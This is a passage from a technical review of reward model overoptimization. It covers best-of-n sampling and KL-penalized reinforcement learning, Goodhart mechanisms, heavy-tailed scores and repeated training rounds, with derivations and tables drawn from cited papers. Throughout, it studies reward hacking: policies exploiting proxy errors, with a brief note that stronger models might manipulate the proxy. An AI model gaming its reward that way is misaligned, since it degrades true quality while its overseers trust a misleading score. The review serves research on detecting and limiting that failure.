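The fits also cover only the height of the peak, not whether the best K moves with log M, which the advice depends on. The researchers located each peak using the gold reward at every n, so a developer who can't measure it would probably do worse.

The experiments also covered only short distances because they reweighted sampled responses instead of using reinforcement learning. Reweighting 8,192 equally likely responses can produce a KL distance of at most log 8,192, about 9 nats, so the rule remains untested at the larger distances that matter for PPO.

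### Problems with answers that a program can check

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, so there is no need for a simulated judge that might share the proxy's mistakes. The first result of this kind, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), is older than Gao and colleagues' curves. The researchers introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems, and trained a verifier, a model that predicts whether a solution is correct, on 100 attempts at each training problem. With models of 6 billion parameters, choosing the solution with the highest verifier score solved more problems as n increased to 400 (about 5 nats), and fewer after that. The researchers suggested that a larger search eventually finds solutions that fool the verifier. They used 100 samples for most of their tests.

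Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, ran a much larger test with newer reward models. They used 10,000 existing responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs, with problems from mathematics and programming benchmarks. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series, average accuracy rose from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192 and was still rising. Average accuracy also rose throughout for the three other reward models in the same table.

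These averages hide falls on individual problems. For the same Skywork model, accuracy on the problems the researchers classed as reward hacking dropped from 15.7% to 4.9% over the same range. (This group consists of problems where accuracy fell, so part of the drop reflects how they chose it.)

Yano and colleagues explain the mixture by comparing the scores of correct and wrong responses. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct response beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from one sample to two helps if a random correct response usually outscores a random wrong one. With very many samples, only the most extreme scores matter. If the scores of wrong responses are more spread out, one of them can come out on top even though wrong responses score lower on average. The two conditions can combine in four ways:

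| A correct response usually outscores a wrong one | Group with the highest extreme scores | Accuracy as n increases |
|---|---|---|
| yes | correct | rises throughout |
| yes | wrong | rises, then falls |
| no | correct | falls, then rises |
| no | wrong | falls throughout |

If both sets of scores follow normal distributions, a curve that rises and then falls turns at roughly

n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

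where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for correct (c) and wrong (w) responses. The turning point is very sensitive to the difference in spread. The average figures for a reward model called RAMO on GSM8K put it at about 20 samples. For the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model on MATH, a harder set of problems, the formula gives about 25,000, which is beyond the range of the test.

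In about 71% of cases, correct responses had the higher average score and wrong responses had the wider spread, which is the formula's condition for an eventual fall. A developer could see a fall less often than that, because many of the turning points may be too far out to reach. The scores also depart from normal distributions. In one check on MATH problems, a normal curve fit RAMO's scores for wrong responses acceptably only about 5% of the time.

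### Cautious scorers

Several groups have tried to reduce the fall in true reward by scoring responses more conservatively. Coste and colleagues combined the scores of their five proxy reward models by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the proxies. A single proxy that overrates a response can still raise the average, but the other two methods guard against this.

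With best-of-n and the 44-million-parameter proxies, all three methods raised the final gold reward above the single-proxy average, by as much as 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Simple averaging still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy, but the two cautious methods did not.

Under PPO, the cautious methods reduced the fall in gold reward but needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to remove it. With that penalty, gold reward stayed near its best level even when the researchers extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered gold reward considerably. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty works much like stopping early, since a heavy penalty avoids the decline but also prevents some of the rise. However, all five proxies in the ensemble were trained on the same comparisons, so they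 can share an error that came from that data.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a single reward model and penalized unfamiliar responses. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical responses from the policy. The network makes larger errors on unusual responses, and they subtracted a multiple of that error from the reward model's score.

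They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy and up to 512 samples. They trained the small network only on responses to GSM8K problems, then also tried it on MATH-500, which has harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard, a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy at the best n, followed by accuracy at n = 512:

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
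|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised peak accuracy and reduced the fall after the peak from 7.7 points to 1.5. Yu and colleagues write that accuracy improved with every increase in n, which is not quite consistent with these figures. The strength of the penalty mattered only moderately. At n = 512, accuracy was above 80% with settings of 0.6 and 0.8, and 72.5% with a setting of 0.2.

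On the two harder tests, using the penalty alone to choose the most familiar-looking response worked better than using the reward model's score, with or without the penalty. Some of this success may come from formatting. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a wrong answer that ignored the required format had one of the highest reward scores among 1,000 responses, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. But the method would also penalize a response that was unusual because it was exceptionally good.

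Stopping early is a simpler precaution. Yano and colleagues devised a rule that estimates the turning point from the scores, without using the correct answers, and stops sampling once n has passed it. With one reward model, from the Allen Institute for AI, the rule used 32% fewer samples at a limit of 8,192 and raised average accuracy from 34.3% to 35.0%. With three Skywork models, it used 21% to 28% fewer samples but changed average accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

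### Where the fall does and does not appear

In some experiments, quality doesn't fall because the scorer is good enough for the amount of optimization applied. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained policies to meet written criteria, and another language model checked each response against those criteria. When the checker was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of judgements, quality peaked at step 200. When it was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%, quality was still improving at the last checkpoint, though it might also have peaked in a longer run.

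The results also depend on which tasks are averaged. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) covers robots that sample several possible actions and carry out the one with the highest predicted reward. Across 60 test cases with imperfect predictions, the rate of safe completion rose slightly, from 43.8% with one sample to 47.0% with 75. In a group of tasks that the researchers picked out because its results declined, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 samples to 70% with 75. On another task, placing a frying pan, the actual reward of the chosen actions fell as the predicted reward rose, with no early improvement.

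Gold reward under best-of-n may have no turning point. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes the same four shapes as Yano and colleagues. It also states a theorem that gold reward under best-of-n can turn at most once if it is bounded and non-negative.

This is too strong, as an invented example shows. Suppose gold reward is 1 for responses whose proxy scores fall between the top 10% and the top 1%, or in the top 0.001%, and 0 for all others. Average gold reward is then 0.09 at n = 1, 0.70 at n = 30, 0.01 at n = 1,000 and almost 1 at n = 1,000,000. Gold reward followed a similar path for Gao and colleagues' riddle about the sponge. Whether gold reward has a single peak therefore depends on how the proxy and gold scores are related, and only measurement can establish it.

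The rise and the peak recur across different models, labels and methods, and better scorers or more data generally bring higher peaks. The exact formulas have much less support. Rafailov and colleagues could not tell the two shapes apart, and Aouad and colleagues' law describes only how high the peak can go. The fall varies most. It may be steep, start beyond the point that optimization reaches, or occur on only some prompts. A developer can't use the original curves to find a safe stopping point and would have to measure it for the particular policy, reward model and tasks.

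## Why the curves rise and why they turn

Gold reward at first rises roughly in proportion to d, the proxy score rises faster, and gold reward can later fall. Short proofs explain the rise and the gap between the two scores. The fall is harder to explain because it depends on which responses the reward model gets wrong, and many imperfect reward models would never cause one.

### How fast gold reward can rise

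Suppose the gold rewards of the starting policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A developer can change the policy in any way that keeps its KL divergence from the start within K nats. Aouad and colleagues prove that average gold reward can then rise by at most σ√(2K), which is the KL half of their law for the amount of data. They use the entropy inequality, which holds for any function f of the response:

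average of f under π ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀) + log(average of e^f under π₀)

The proof takes three steps:

1. Let f = t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward and t is any positive number. The left side becomes t times the gain in gold reward.
2. For a normal distribution, the average of e^f under π₀ is exp(t²σ²/2). Taking the logarithm and dividing by t gives: gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.
3. This holds for every t, so take the one that makes the right side smallest, t = √(2K)/σ. The two terms are then equal and add up to σ√(2K).

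Aouad and colleagues trace the square root to Russo and Zou (2016), who studied the bias that arises when analysts look at their data before deciding what to report. Mroueh (2024) studied the trade-off between reward and distance for language models.

Since d = √K, the ceiling is a straight line in d, √2·σ·d, which accounts for the linear term αd in both fitted formulas. The reinforcement learning formula exceeds the ceiling near the start, where its slope is infinite. This has no practical importance, because with σ = 1 and the invented coefficients used earlier (α = 0.5 and β = 0.2), it happens only when K is below about 0.0001 nats.

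To reach the ceiling, a policy has to multiply each response's starting probability by exp(tR), which slides the whole bell curve upwards without changing its width. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims for a policy of the same form, with the proxy score in place of gold reward. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives the standard derivation. To maximize the average score minus β times the KL divergence, differentiate with respect to each response's probability, with the probabilities constrained to add up to one:

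R(x, y) − β · [1 + log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] + constant = 0

Solving for π gives the exponential reweighting that Yang and colleagues described, with c = 1/β. Each response's weight is exp(R(x, y)/β), so a smaller penalty coefficient β means stronger reweighting.

Best-of-n reweights responses differently but comes close to the ceiling when rewards are normal. The table shows what it would gain by selecting on gold reward itself, with σ = 1:

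| n | KL (nats) | Ceiling on the gain | Average gain from best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 |

### Why the proxy score runs ahead

Developers can only select on the proxy. In the simplest model of its errors, the proxy score is the gold reward plus noise that has nothing to do with quality, and both are normal. Gao and colleagues work out the gold reward to expect from a response with a given proxy score:

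expected gold gain = proxy gain × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

Both gains are relative to the average response. If gold rewards have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25, the fraction is 0.8. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy then has an expected gold reward 1.6 points above average. With a budget of 8 nats, the policy with the highest proxy score gains 4.47 on the proxy and 3.58 in gold reward, a gap of 0.89 without any overoptimization. A perfect proxy would have allowed a gold gain of 4.

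This effect is called regressional Goodhart, a name from Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 classification of the ways measures fail. Gao and colleagues suggest that the proxy score's slope minus α measures how much optimization goes into selecting noise. In the normal model, the ideal policy's α is √2·σ times the correlation between proxy and gold, so better proxies should have a larger α. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning results do not match this prediction well, because the same α fit proxies of every size.

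The fraction in the formula is a positive constant, so gold reward always rises when the proxy score does. More noise slows the rise but cannot turn it into a fall. Gao and colleagues concluded that the falls they measured must come from noise that breaks these assumptions or from another kind of error.

### A rare bad answer with the highest score

Some proxy errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates every gold reward by the same constant. The proxy still ranks all responses correctly, so best-of-n never makes gold reward fall.

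Errors that are independent of quality also have limited effects, whatever their distribution. Between two responses with the same error, the better one has the higher proxy score, so higher quality never lowers a response's chance of selection. Best-of-n may lose some of its gain, but its average gold reward can't fall below the starting policy's. Exponential reweighting can't lose even part of its gain, as long as the averages involved are finite. The weight exp((gold + error)/β) splits into exp(gold/β) × exp(error/β), and the second factor is independent of quality. Reducing the penalty therefore always raises gold reward.

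Optimization can therefore leave a policy worse than it started only if the proxy's errors are related to quality. Gans gives a small example with three possible responses to a prompt. The gold reward is the probability that a response is acceptable. The proxy score is 0.6 times the gold reward plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, which is strongest in the bad response.

| Response | Starting probability | Gold reward | Proxy score |
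|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

This proxy would do well in an ordinary test. On the starting policy's responses, its correlation with gold reward is 0.88, and it ranks 92% of pairs of different responses correctly. All of its mistakes involve the bad answer, which it scores 0.02 higher than any other.

Gans shows that as the KL penalty shrinks to nothing, reinforcement learning ends up always giving the bad answer. Calculating the steps in between shows a rise first, for both methods. (Each row below pairs similar stages of the two curves, not equal KL.)

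| n | Gold reward, best-of-n | 1/β | Gold reward, exponential reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.743 | 0 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.844 | 29 | 0.862 |
| 19 | 0.741 | 121 | 0.743 |
| 100 | 0.466 | 200 | 0.555 |

At first, both methods mainly replace mediocre answers with good ones. The best-of-n curve turns down because the bad answer appears about once in 50 samples, so it is usually absent from small batches but present in large ones. The exponential reweighting curve turns down because the good answer scores 0.14 points above the mediocre one but only 0.02 below the bad one. Light reweighting is enough to largely replace the mediocre answer with the good one, but replacing the good answer with the bad one takes much more.

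### Errors outside the training data

Reward models are likely to make such mistakes on responses unlike those in their training data. For example, a reward model that has learned to reward length may keep doing so for answers longer than any in its training data, where extra length no longer helps. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues expected it to be the main cause of the falls they measured and of the β term in both formulas. On this view, β shrinks as proxies grow because larger proxies remain reliable further from their training data. They did not test this interpretation of the fits separately.

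It does fit the shape of the best-of-n curve. Suppose proxy scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and responses with proxy score s have an average gold reward of as − bs², so that gold reward rises with the score at first and later falls. Exponential reweighting moves the average score up by √2·d and leaves the spread unchanged. Average gold reward therefore changes by

√2·a·d − 2b·d²

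This is the best-of-n formula, with α = √2·a and β = 2b. The calculation assumes that the relationship between proxy and gold scores bends, without explaining why, and best-of-n only approximates exponential reweighting. Still, it shows that a proxy that gradually stops tracking quality is enough to produce a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues also considered policies that manipulate the proxy. They thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable ones.

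### Wide spreads and heavy tails

High scores can also go to poor responses simply because the scores of poor responses vary more, as in the turning-point formula from Yano and colleagues. Since the largest of n normal draws lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one when

μ_c + σ_c√(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 log n)

Solving for n gives the formula. It marks approximately where the two maxima cross, which is not exactly where accuracy peaks.

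Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied the more extreme case where proxy scores under the starting policy are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. They proved that some policy then has an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

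The proof constructs a policy that makes scores above a very high threshold slightly less rare. Suppose a response from the original policy scores above x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1. A new policy that exceeds 1,000 in 1% of its responses, instead of one in a billion, raises the average score by about 15 and has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original. A policy that exceeds a million in one response out of 100,000 raises the average by about the same amount, but its KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the probability were e^(−x) instead, exceeding 1,000 in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

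These policies leave almost every response unchanged, so gold reward stays about where it started unless it is heavy-tailed too. A KL penalty can't rule them out, because their KL divergence is almost zero. The failure therefore requires a light-tailed gold reward and errors extreme enough to make the proxy score heavy-tailed, but the errors don't have to be related to quality.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. If developers simply subtract β times the KL divergence, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy score and KL will both keep growing, so gold reward could grow too. They are more worried about training that caps the KL divergence or adjusts the penalty to hold it near a target. A policy that already has a very high proxy score can then raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme, and lower the quality of its ordinary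 responses to stay within the cap.

Other ways of selecting responses have the same weakness. Kwa and colleagues also considered keeping only responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the noise is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail than gold reward, nearly all extremely high scores come from extreme errors, so as the threshold rises, the average gold reward of the remaining responses returns to that of the starting policy.

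With light tails, Kwa and colleagues prove that gold reward grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks, but only if the errors are independent of quality and gold reward has no upper bound. Having errors that average zero at every level of quality is not enough. In their example, gold reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exactly right except for responses within one standard deviation of the mean, whose scores have added noise with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all of the highest scores then go to these middling responses. However high the threshold, average gold reward never gets far beyond 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the middling responses, the better ones still have an advantage, which pushes the limit up to 1.)

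To find out whether real reward models' scores have heavy tails, they examined two open models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the larger model's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences that the larger model would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the Llama model was extremely unlikely to write it. Using it for 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the Llama model and raise the average score by about 0.02.

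Kwa and colleagues therefore doubt that heavy tails caused the falls in Gao and colleagues' experiment. They suspect that responses with large positive errors also tend to have features that lower their true quality, as in Gans's example. They allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open ones too. Developers can remove a heavy tail by clipping the reward, but this creates a new error when the true reward is heavy-tailed. A stock-trading agent with a clipped reward, for instance, has no reason to avoid enormous losses.

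### How often a best-of-n curve can turn

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that gold reward can turn at most once under best-of-n sampling. The theorem is too strong, as the counterexample in the previous section shows, but a small change to the proof makes it correct.

They assume that no two responses have the same score. If g(u) is the gold reward at proxy rank u (the quantile used earlier to calculate the KL divergence), the average gold reward under best-of-n is

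G(n) = ∫ g(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

The theorem requires that increasing n always raises the weight on higher ranks relative to lower ones, and that the rate at which the logarithm of the weight changes with n increases with rank. For best-of-n, this rate is 1/n + log u, where u is the rank, and both conditions hold.

The slope of G is the average of g(u) × (1/n + log u). Because g is never negative, this product changes sign only once as u increases, for any given n. Khalaf and colleagues apply a classical theorem that averaging a function with weights of this kind cannot add sign changes, and conclude that the slope changes sign at most once as n increases. However, the theorem applies to a fixed function, and this product changes with n.

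Integrating by parts avoids the problem when g is smooth:

G′(n) = ∫ g′(u) · (−log u) · uⁿ du

Now n appears only in the weight uⁿ, so the classical theorem applies. The factor −log u is positive, so the best-of-n curve can turn no more often than g does. If gold reward has a single peak as proxy rank increases, the curve has at most one peak.

For example, suppose the gold reward at proxy rank u is g(u) = u − u³⁰. Gold reward then rises with proxy rank up to about the 89th percentile and falls to zero at the top. Average gold reward is 0.47 with one sample, peaks at 0.69 with five or six, returns to 0.47 with 30, and falls to 0.22 with 100. Best-of-30 sampling can therefore do no better than a single sample, even when the proxy correctly orders nearly nine-tenths of responses.

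Khalaf and colleagues use the condition G′(n) = 0 to choose n. Their method needs gold scores for a sample of responses, so a developer would have to pay once for a more reliable judge to calibrate it. If the curve has several peaks, the method could select the wrong one. They also tested a softer rule that picks one of the n responses at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be picked. In a simulation where the proxy misjudged only the top 5% of responses, the soft rule gained about 10% over ordinary best-of-n from around 50 samples onwards.

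### Reweighting by rank or by score

Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, which depends only on rank and never exceeds n. The exponential weight in reinforcement learning depends on the size of the score and has no such cap.

Suppose the bad answer in Gans's example had a proxy score of 6.4 instead of 0.64. It was already ranked first, so the best-of-n results would not change. With four samples, its probability couldn't exceed 8%, four times its starting value. Exponential reweighting with 1/β = 1 would give it a probability of 88%, up from about 2% with the original score. A single extremely high score is therefore more dangerous in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n.

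The two methods nearly coincide when scores are spread evenly, so that the score itself works like a rank. Near the top, log u is close to u − 1, so

n·uⁿ⁻¹ ≈ n · exp(−(n − 1)(1 − u))

This is exponential reweighting with 1/β = n − 1. Khalaf and colleagues get a closer match by making the number of samples one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. With evenly spread scores, this variant needs at most 0.007 nats more than exponential reweighting to reach the same average proxy score. They suggest using it in place of reinforcement learning to avoid training a new model for every value of β. The match applies to reinforcement learning on ranks, but developers usually train on raw scores.

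### Whether best-of-n makes good use of its samples

Best-of-n may not be the best way to use an imperfect proxy, even with a well-chosen n. Two papers reach different conclusions about this. In the first, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) assume that the proxy's mean squared error is small on the starting policy's responses, and they judge each method by average gold reward. They find that best-of-n is suboptimal in general and propose a variant that penalizes responses that are unlikely under the starting policy.

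A reward model with a small average error can still misjudge the responses it ranks highest. If the mean squared error is 0.01 and all of it falls on 1% of responses, the score of each of those responses is off by a full point. With 100 samples, best-of-n may pick one of those responses most of the time.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that these are the wrong measures for most language-model tasks. Developers usually have comparisons, not numerical gold rewards. Squared error also depends on the scale of the proxy's scores, while best-of-n depends only on how the proxy ranks responses. Sriraman and Block instead measure the proxy by how often it disagrees with gold reward about which of two responses is better, and the method by its win rate against the starting policy. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen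 n is optimal, and the earlier variant can be arbitrarily worse.

The results do not contradict each other. Huang and colleagues had already found that tuned best-of-n is optimal when every answer is either right or wrong, which makes average reward and win rate equivalent. According to Sriraman and Block, tuned best-of-n also mostly performed better than the variant or needed fewer samples in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Sriraman and Block also show that a low rate of disagreement about pairs doesn't guarantee a good average gold reward.

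Which result matters more depends on how much harm a bad answer can do. Win rate counts every loss equally, whether the answer is slightly worse or seriously harmful. A developer mainly worried about rare, severe failures should therefore care more about average gold reward, which makes the case against best-of-n stronger.

Neither result guarantees that a large n is safe. In Gans's example, best-of-4 wins 67% of comparisons with the starting policy, counting ties as half, while best-of-100 wins 11%. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that penalizes raising a response's probability beyond a set multiple of its starting value. They prove that the variant's performance does not decay as the number of samples grows.

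### The logarithm that no theory derives

Exponential reweighting gives the optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but PPO doesn't pass through a series of such policies during training. Gao and colleagues used no penalty in most runs, so the formula gives only the end point, where all probability is on the highest-scoring response. The policies they measured along the way depended on PPO's updates, which change shared parameters and so alter the probabilities even of responses that PPO never sampled.

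No one has yet derived the log d term in the reinforcement learning formula from theory. The argument from a gradual bend gives a quadratic, and it applies to ideal reinforcement learning at least as well as to best-of-n. If the proxy score rose linearly with d under both methods, and gold reward depended only on the proxy score, the two gold curves would differ only by a horizontal stretch. The fitted formulas have different forms, so at least one of these conditions must be false. Gao and colleagues' data suggest that both are, since the proxy scores did not fit straight lines well and PPO peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n.

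The logarithm may also be just a convenient description, since a quadratic in d fitted the win rates reported by Rafailov and colleagues about as well. Gao and colleagues' prediction about repeated rounds depends on the logarithmic term, so it is based on a fitted curve, not on an understanding of why PPO produces that curve.

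## What mathematics predicts when rounds are repeated

If every round works exactly as intended, the theory of a single round extends to many. The predictions then depend mainly on whether the reward model's errors change between rounds. Many small rounds amount to one large one if the errors stay the same, but the gains can add up if each new reward model has unrelated errors.

### Repeating best-of-n with the same reward model

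Sessa and colleagues point out that M rounds of best-of-n distillation with the same reward model are equivalent to a single round of best-of-n^M. Two rounds of best-of-4 equal one round of best-of-16. This follows from the quantiles used earlier to calculate the KL divergence. The best of n responses falls below quantile u with probability uⁿ. After perfect distillation, a single response from the new policy falls below u with that same probability, so the best of n responses from the new policy falls below u with probability (uⁿ)ⁿ, or u to the power n². Each further round multiplies the exponent by n.

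The argument assumes that distillation is exact and that the reward model ranks all responses in the same order every time, without ties. The rounds then move the policy along the single-round curve, and nothing resets. With the invented best-of-n coefficients used earlier (α = 1 and β = 0.25), rounds of best-of-4 give:

| Round | Equivalent n | KL from the original policy (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
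| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 256 | 4.55 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 10.09 | 0.65 |

By round 13 the policy is worse than the original. Developers normally don't optimize this far because it takes too many samples, but repeated rounds need far fewer. Best-of-65,536 needs 65,536 samples per answer, whereas eight rounds of best-of-4 reach the same point with only 32 samples for each prompt used in training.

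Measuring each round only from its own starting point also understates how far the policy has moved. The KL divergence from the previous policy is 0.64 nats in each round, which adds up to 5.1 nats over eight rounds, but the divergence from the original policy is twice that.

*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proved that the process converges to a policy that, as judged by the reward model, no other policy can beat more than half the time. If a single response has the highest score, the final policy always gives that response, so its gold reward depends entirely on whether the reward model scored that response accurately.

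They also studied a version that mixes the original policy back in after each round. In the simplest form, the next policy's probabilities are proportional to the selected distribution raised to the power w, times the original distribution raised to the power 1 − w. If every response is individually rare, a policy equivalent to best-of-N becomes equivalent to best-of-N′, where

N′ = w·n·N + 1 − w

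With n = 4 and w = 0.2, N settles at 4. With w = 0.5, N roughly doubles every round until the policy runs out of higher-scoring responses. Giving the original policy half the weight is therefore not enough to stop the growth; w has to be below 1/n.

Distillation is only approximate in practice, but in Sessa and colleagues' training runs, repeated small rounds gave much the same trade-off between reward and KL as single larger rounds.

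### Moving the reference policy in KL-penalized training

Training with a KL penalty has a similar identity. If each round measures the penalty from the policy that the last round produced, the ideal policy after round t is

π_t(y | x) ∝ π_{t−1}(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

Substituting each round into the next adds up the exponents. After T rounds,

π_T(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(T · R(x, y)/β)

This is the ideal policy for one round with a penalty weight of β/T. Ten rounds at a weight of 0.1 have the same optimum as one round at 0.01, so a penalty that looks strong in every round can be weak overall. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) notes the same accumulation in training diffusion models, which mostly generate images.

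The identity requires each round to have only one optimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. If π* is the ideal policy for a round that starts at π₀, then for any other policy π,

average score − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = constant − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The right-hand side is largest only when π equals π*. If imperfect training produces a different policy, the value is lower by β times that policy's KL divergence from π*.

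Gans's example illustrates what both identities imply for gold reward. In it, a reward model slightly overrates a rare bad answer, and the original policy has a gold reward of 0.74.

| Round | Best-of-4, distilled each time | KL penalty with 1/β = 29, reference moved each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.69 |

Four rounds of best-of-4 raise the bad answer's share of the output from 2% to 99%. The penalized policy declines more slowly because the bad answer scores only slightly higher than the good one.

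Developers can also move the reference only part of the way toward the latest policy, by making it proportional to the latest policy to the power a, times the original policy to the power 1 − a. Each round then multiplies the strength of the earlier reweighting by a before adding its own. The total strength never exceeds 1/(1 − a) times that of a single round, which is ten times for a = 0.9.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of partial update for IPO, one of the methods that train directly on comparisons. In its model, the comparisons involve responses from a mixture of the latest policy and a fixed one. The paper proves that if people's preferences follow a sufficiently consistent order, a fully moving reference (*a* = 1) drives the policy to a single response. With *a* below 1, some variety remains, but it shrinks as *a* approaches 1.

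Preferences can also form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and then no set of scores describes them. As one response becomes common, the response that beats it gains an advantage, so the policy can oscillate indefinitely. Chen and colleagues found both behaviours in simulations based on human ratings of sets of four responses, though they did not train language models. They also proved that, whatever the preferences, the policy settles down if the updates are small enough and the reference stays close enough to the original.

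The β/T identity describes the optimum of each round, which real training may not reach. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derived the identity in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and tested whether a weaker penalty could replace a moving reference. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to judge the summaries. A 1-billion-parameter policy beat the dataset's summaries 62% of the time with a fixed reference and 78% with a moving one, and no fixed penalty weight matched the moving reference's gold reward. The two kinds of reference performed about equally for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy from another model family.

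Ackermann and colleagues attribute the advantage to long training within each round. After the reward stopped rising, the policy moved to regions where small changes in its parameters hardly affected the score, and the proxy was more accurate on its responses there. The identity doesn't include the path of training, so it can't predict such an effect.

### A new reward model in every round

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict what happens when developers collect new labels and train a new reward model in each round. Suppose k rounds together cover a distance d, with d/k in each. If every round follows the same curve, the total gold reward is

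k · (d/k) · [α − β log(d/k)] = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The left-hand side is simply k copies of the single-round curve, placed end to end. The best total is therefore k times the single-round peak, and the policy reaches it at k times the distance, or k² times the KL divergence. For the invented coefficients α = 0.5 and β = 0.2:

| Rounds | Gold reward at a total distance of 8 (64 nats) | Highest possible gold reward | Total distance at the highest point |
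|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 1.79 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 2.89 | 3.59 | 17.9 |

At a fixed total distance, extra rounds add βd log k. The α term doesn't change, and Gao and colleagues conclude that retraining does not reduce the kind of overoptimization that α captures, such as selection for random noise.

The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. This requires each new reward model to be as reliable on the latest policy's responses as the first one was on the original policy's, and the policy to have as much room to improve as before. The formula also assumes that distances add up, so that k rounds of length d/k take the policy a distance d from the original. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on how KL grew in their PPO runs.

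Together, these assumptions describe the most optimistic case, in which the policy keeps its gains each round and the new reward model has none of the old one's faults. Damage from overshooting still carries over. If each round runs to a distance of 8, gold reward rises by 0.90 and then falls by 0.22, and the next round starts from there, so the reward follows a rising sawtooth. If each round runs beyond a distance of 12.2, where a single round's gain is gone, every round ends lower than it began and the losses accumulate.

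Neither assumption can hold indefinitely. With constant coefficients, gold reward grows without limit as rounds are added, but a policy that already gives excellent answers has little left to gain. The formula also implies that a developer should divide a fixed distance into as many rounds as possible, because its slope becomes infinite as distance approaches zero. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds and below some minimum distance per round, and that finding this minimum needs further research.

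If scores are normally distributed and the reward model stays the same, the distances d covered by ideal KL-penalized rounds add up exactly. With distilled best-of-n, the total distance is much less than the sum. Eight rounds of best-of-4 each cover a distance of 0.8, which sums to 6.4, but the final policy is only 3.2 from the original.

The formula also assumes that each round starts from the previous round's policy. If the policy were reset each round, new labels would help only by producing a better reward model.

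### Errors that partly carry over

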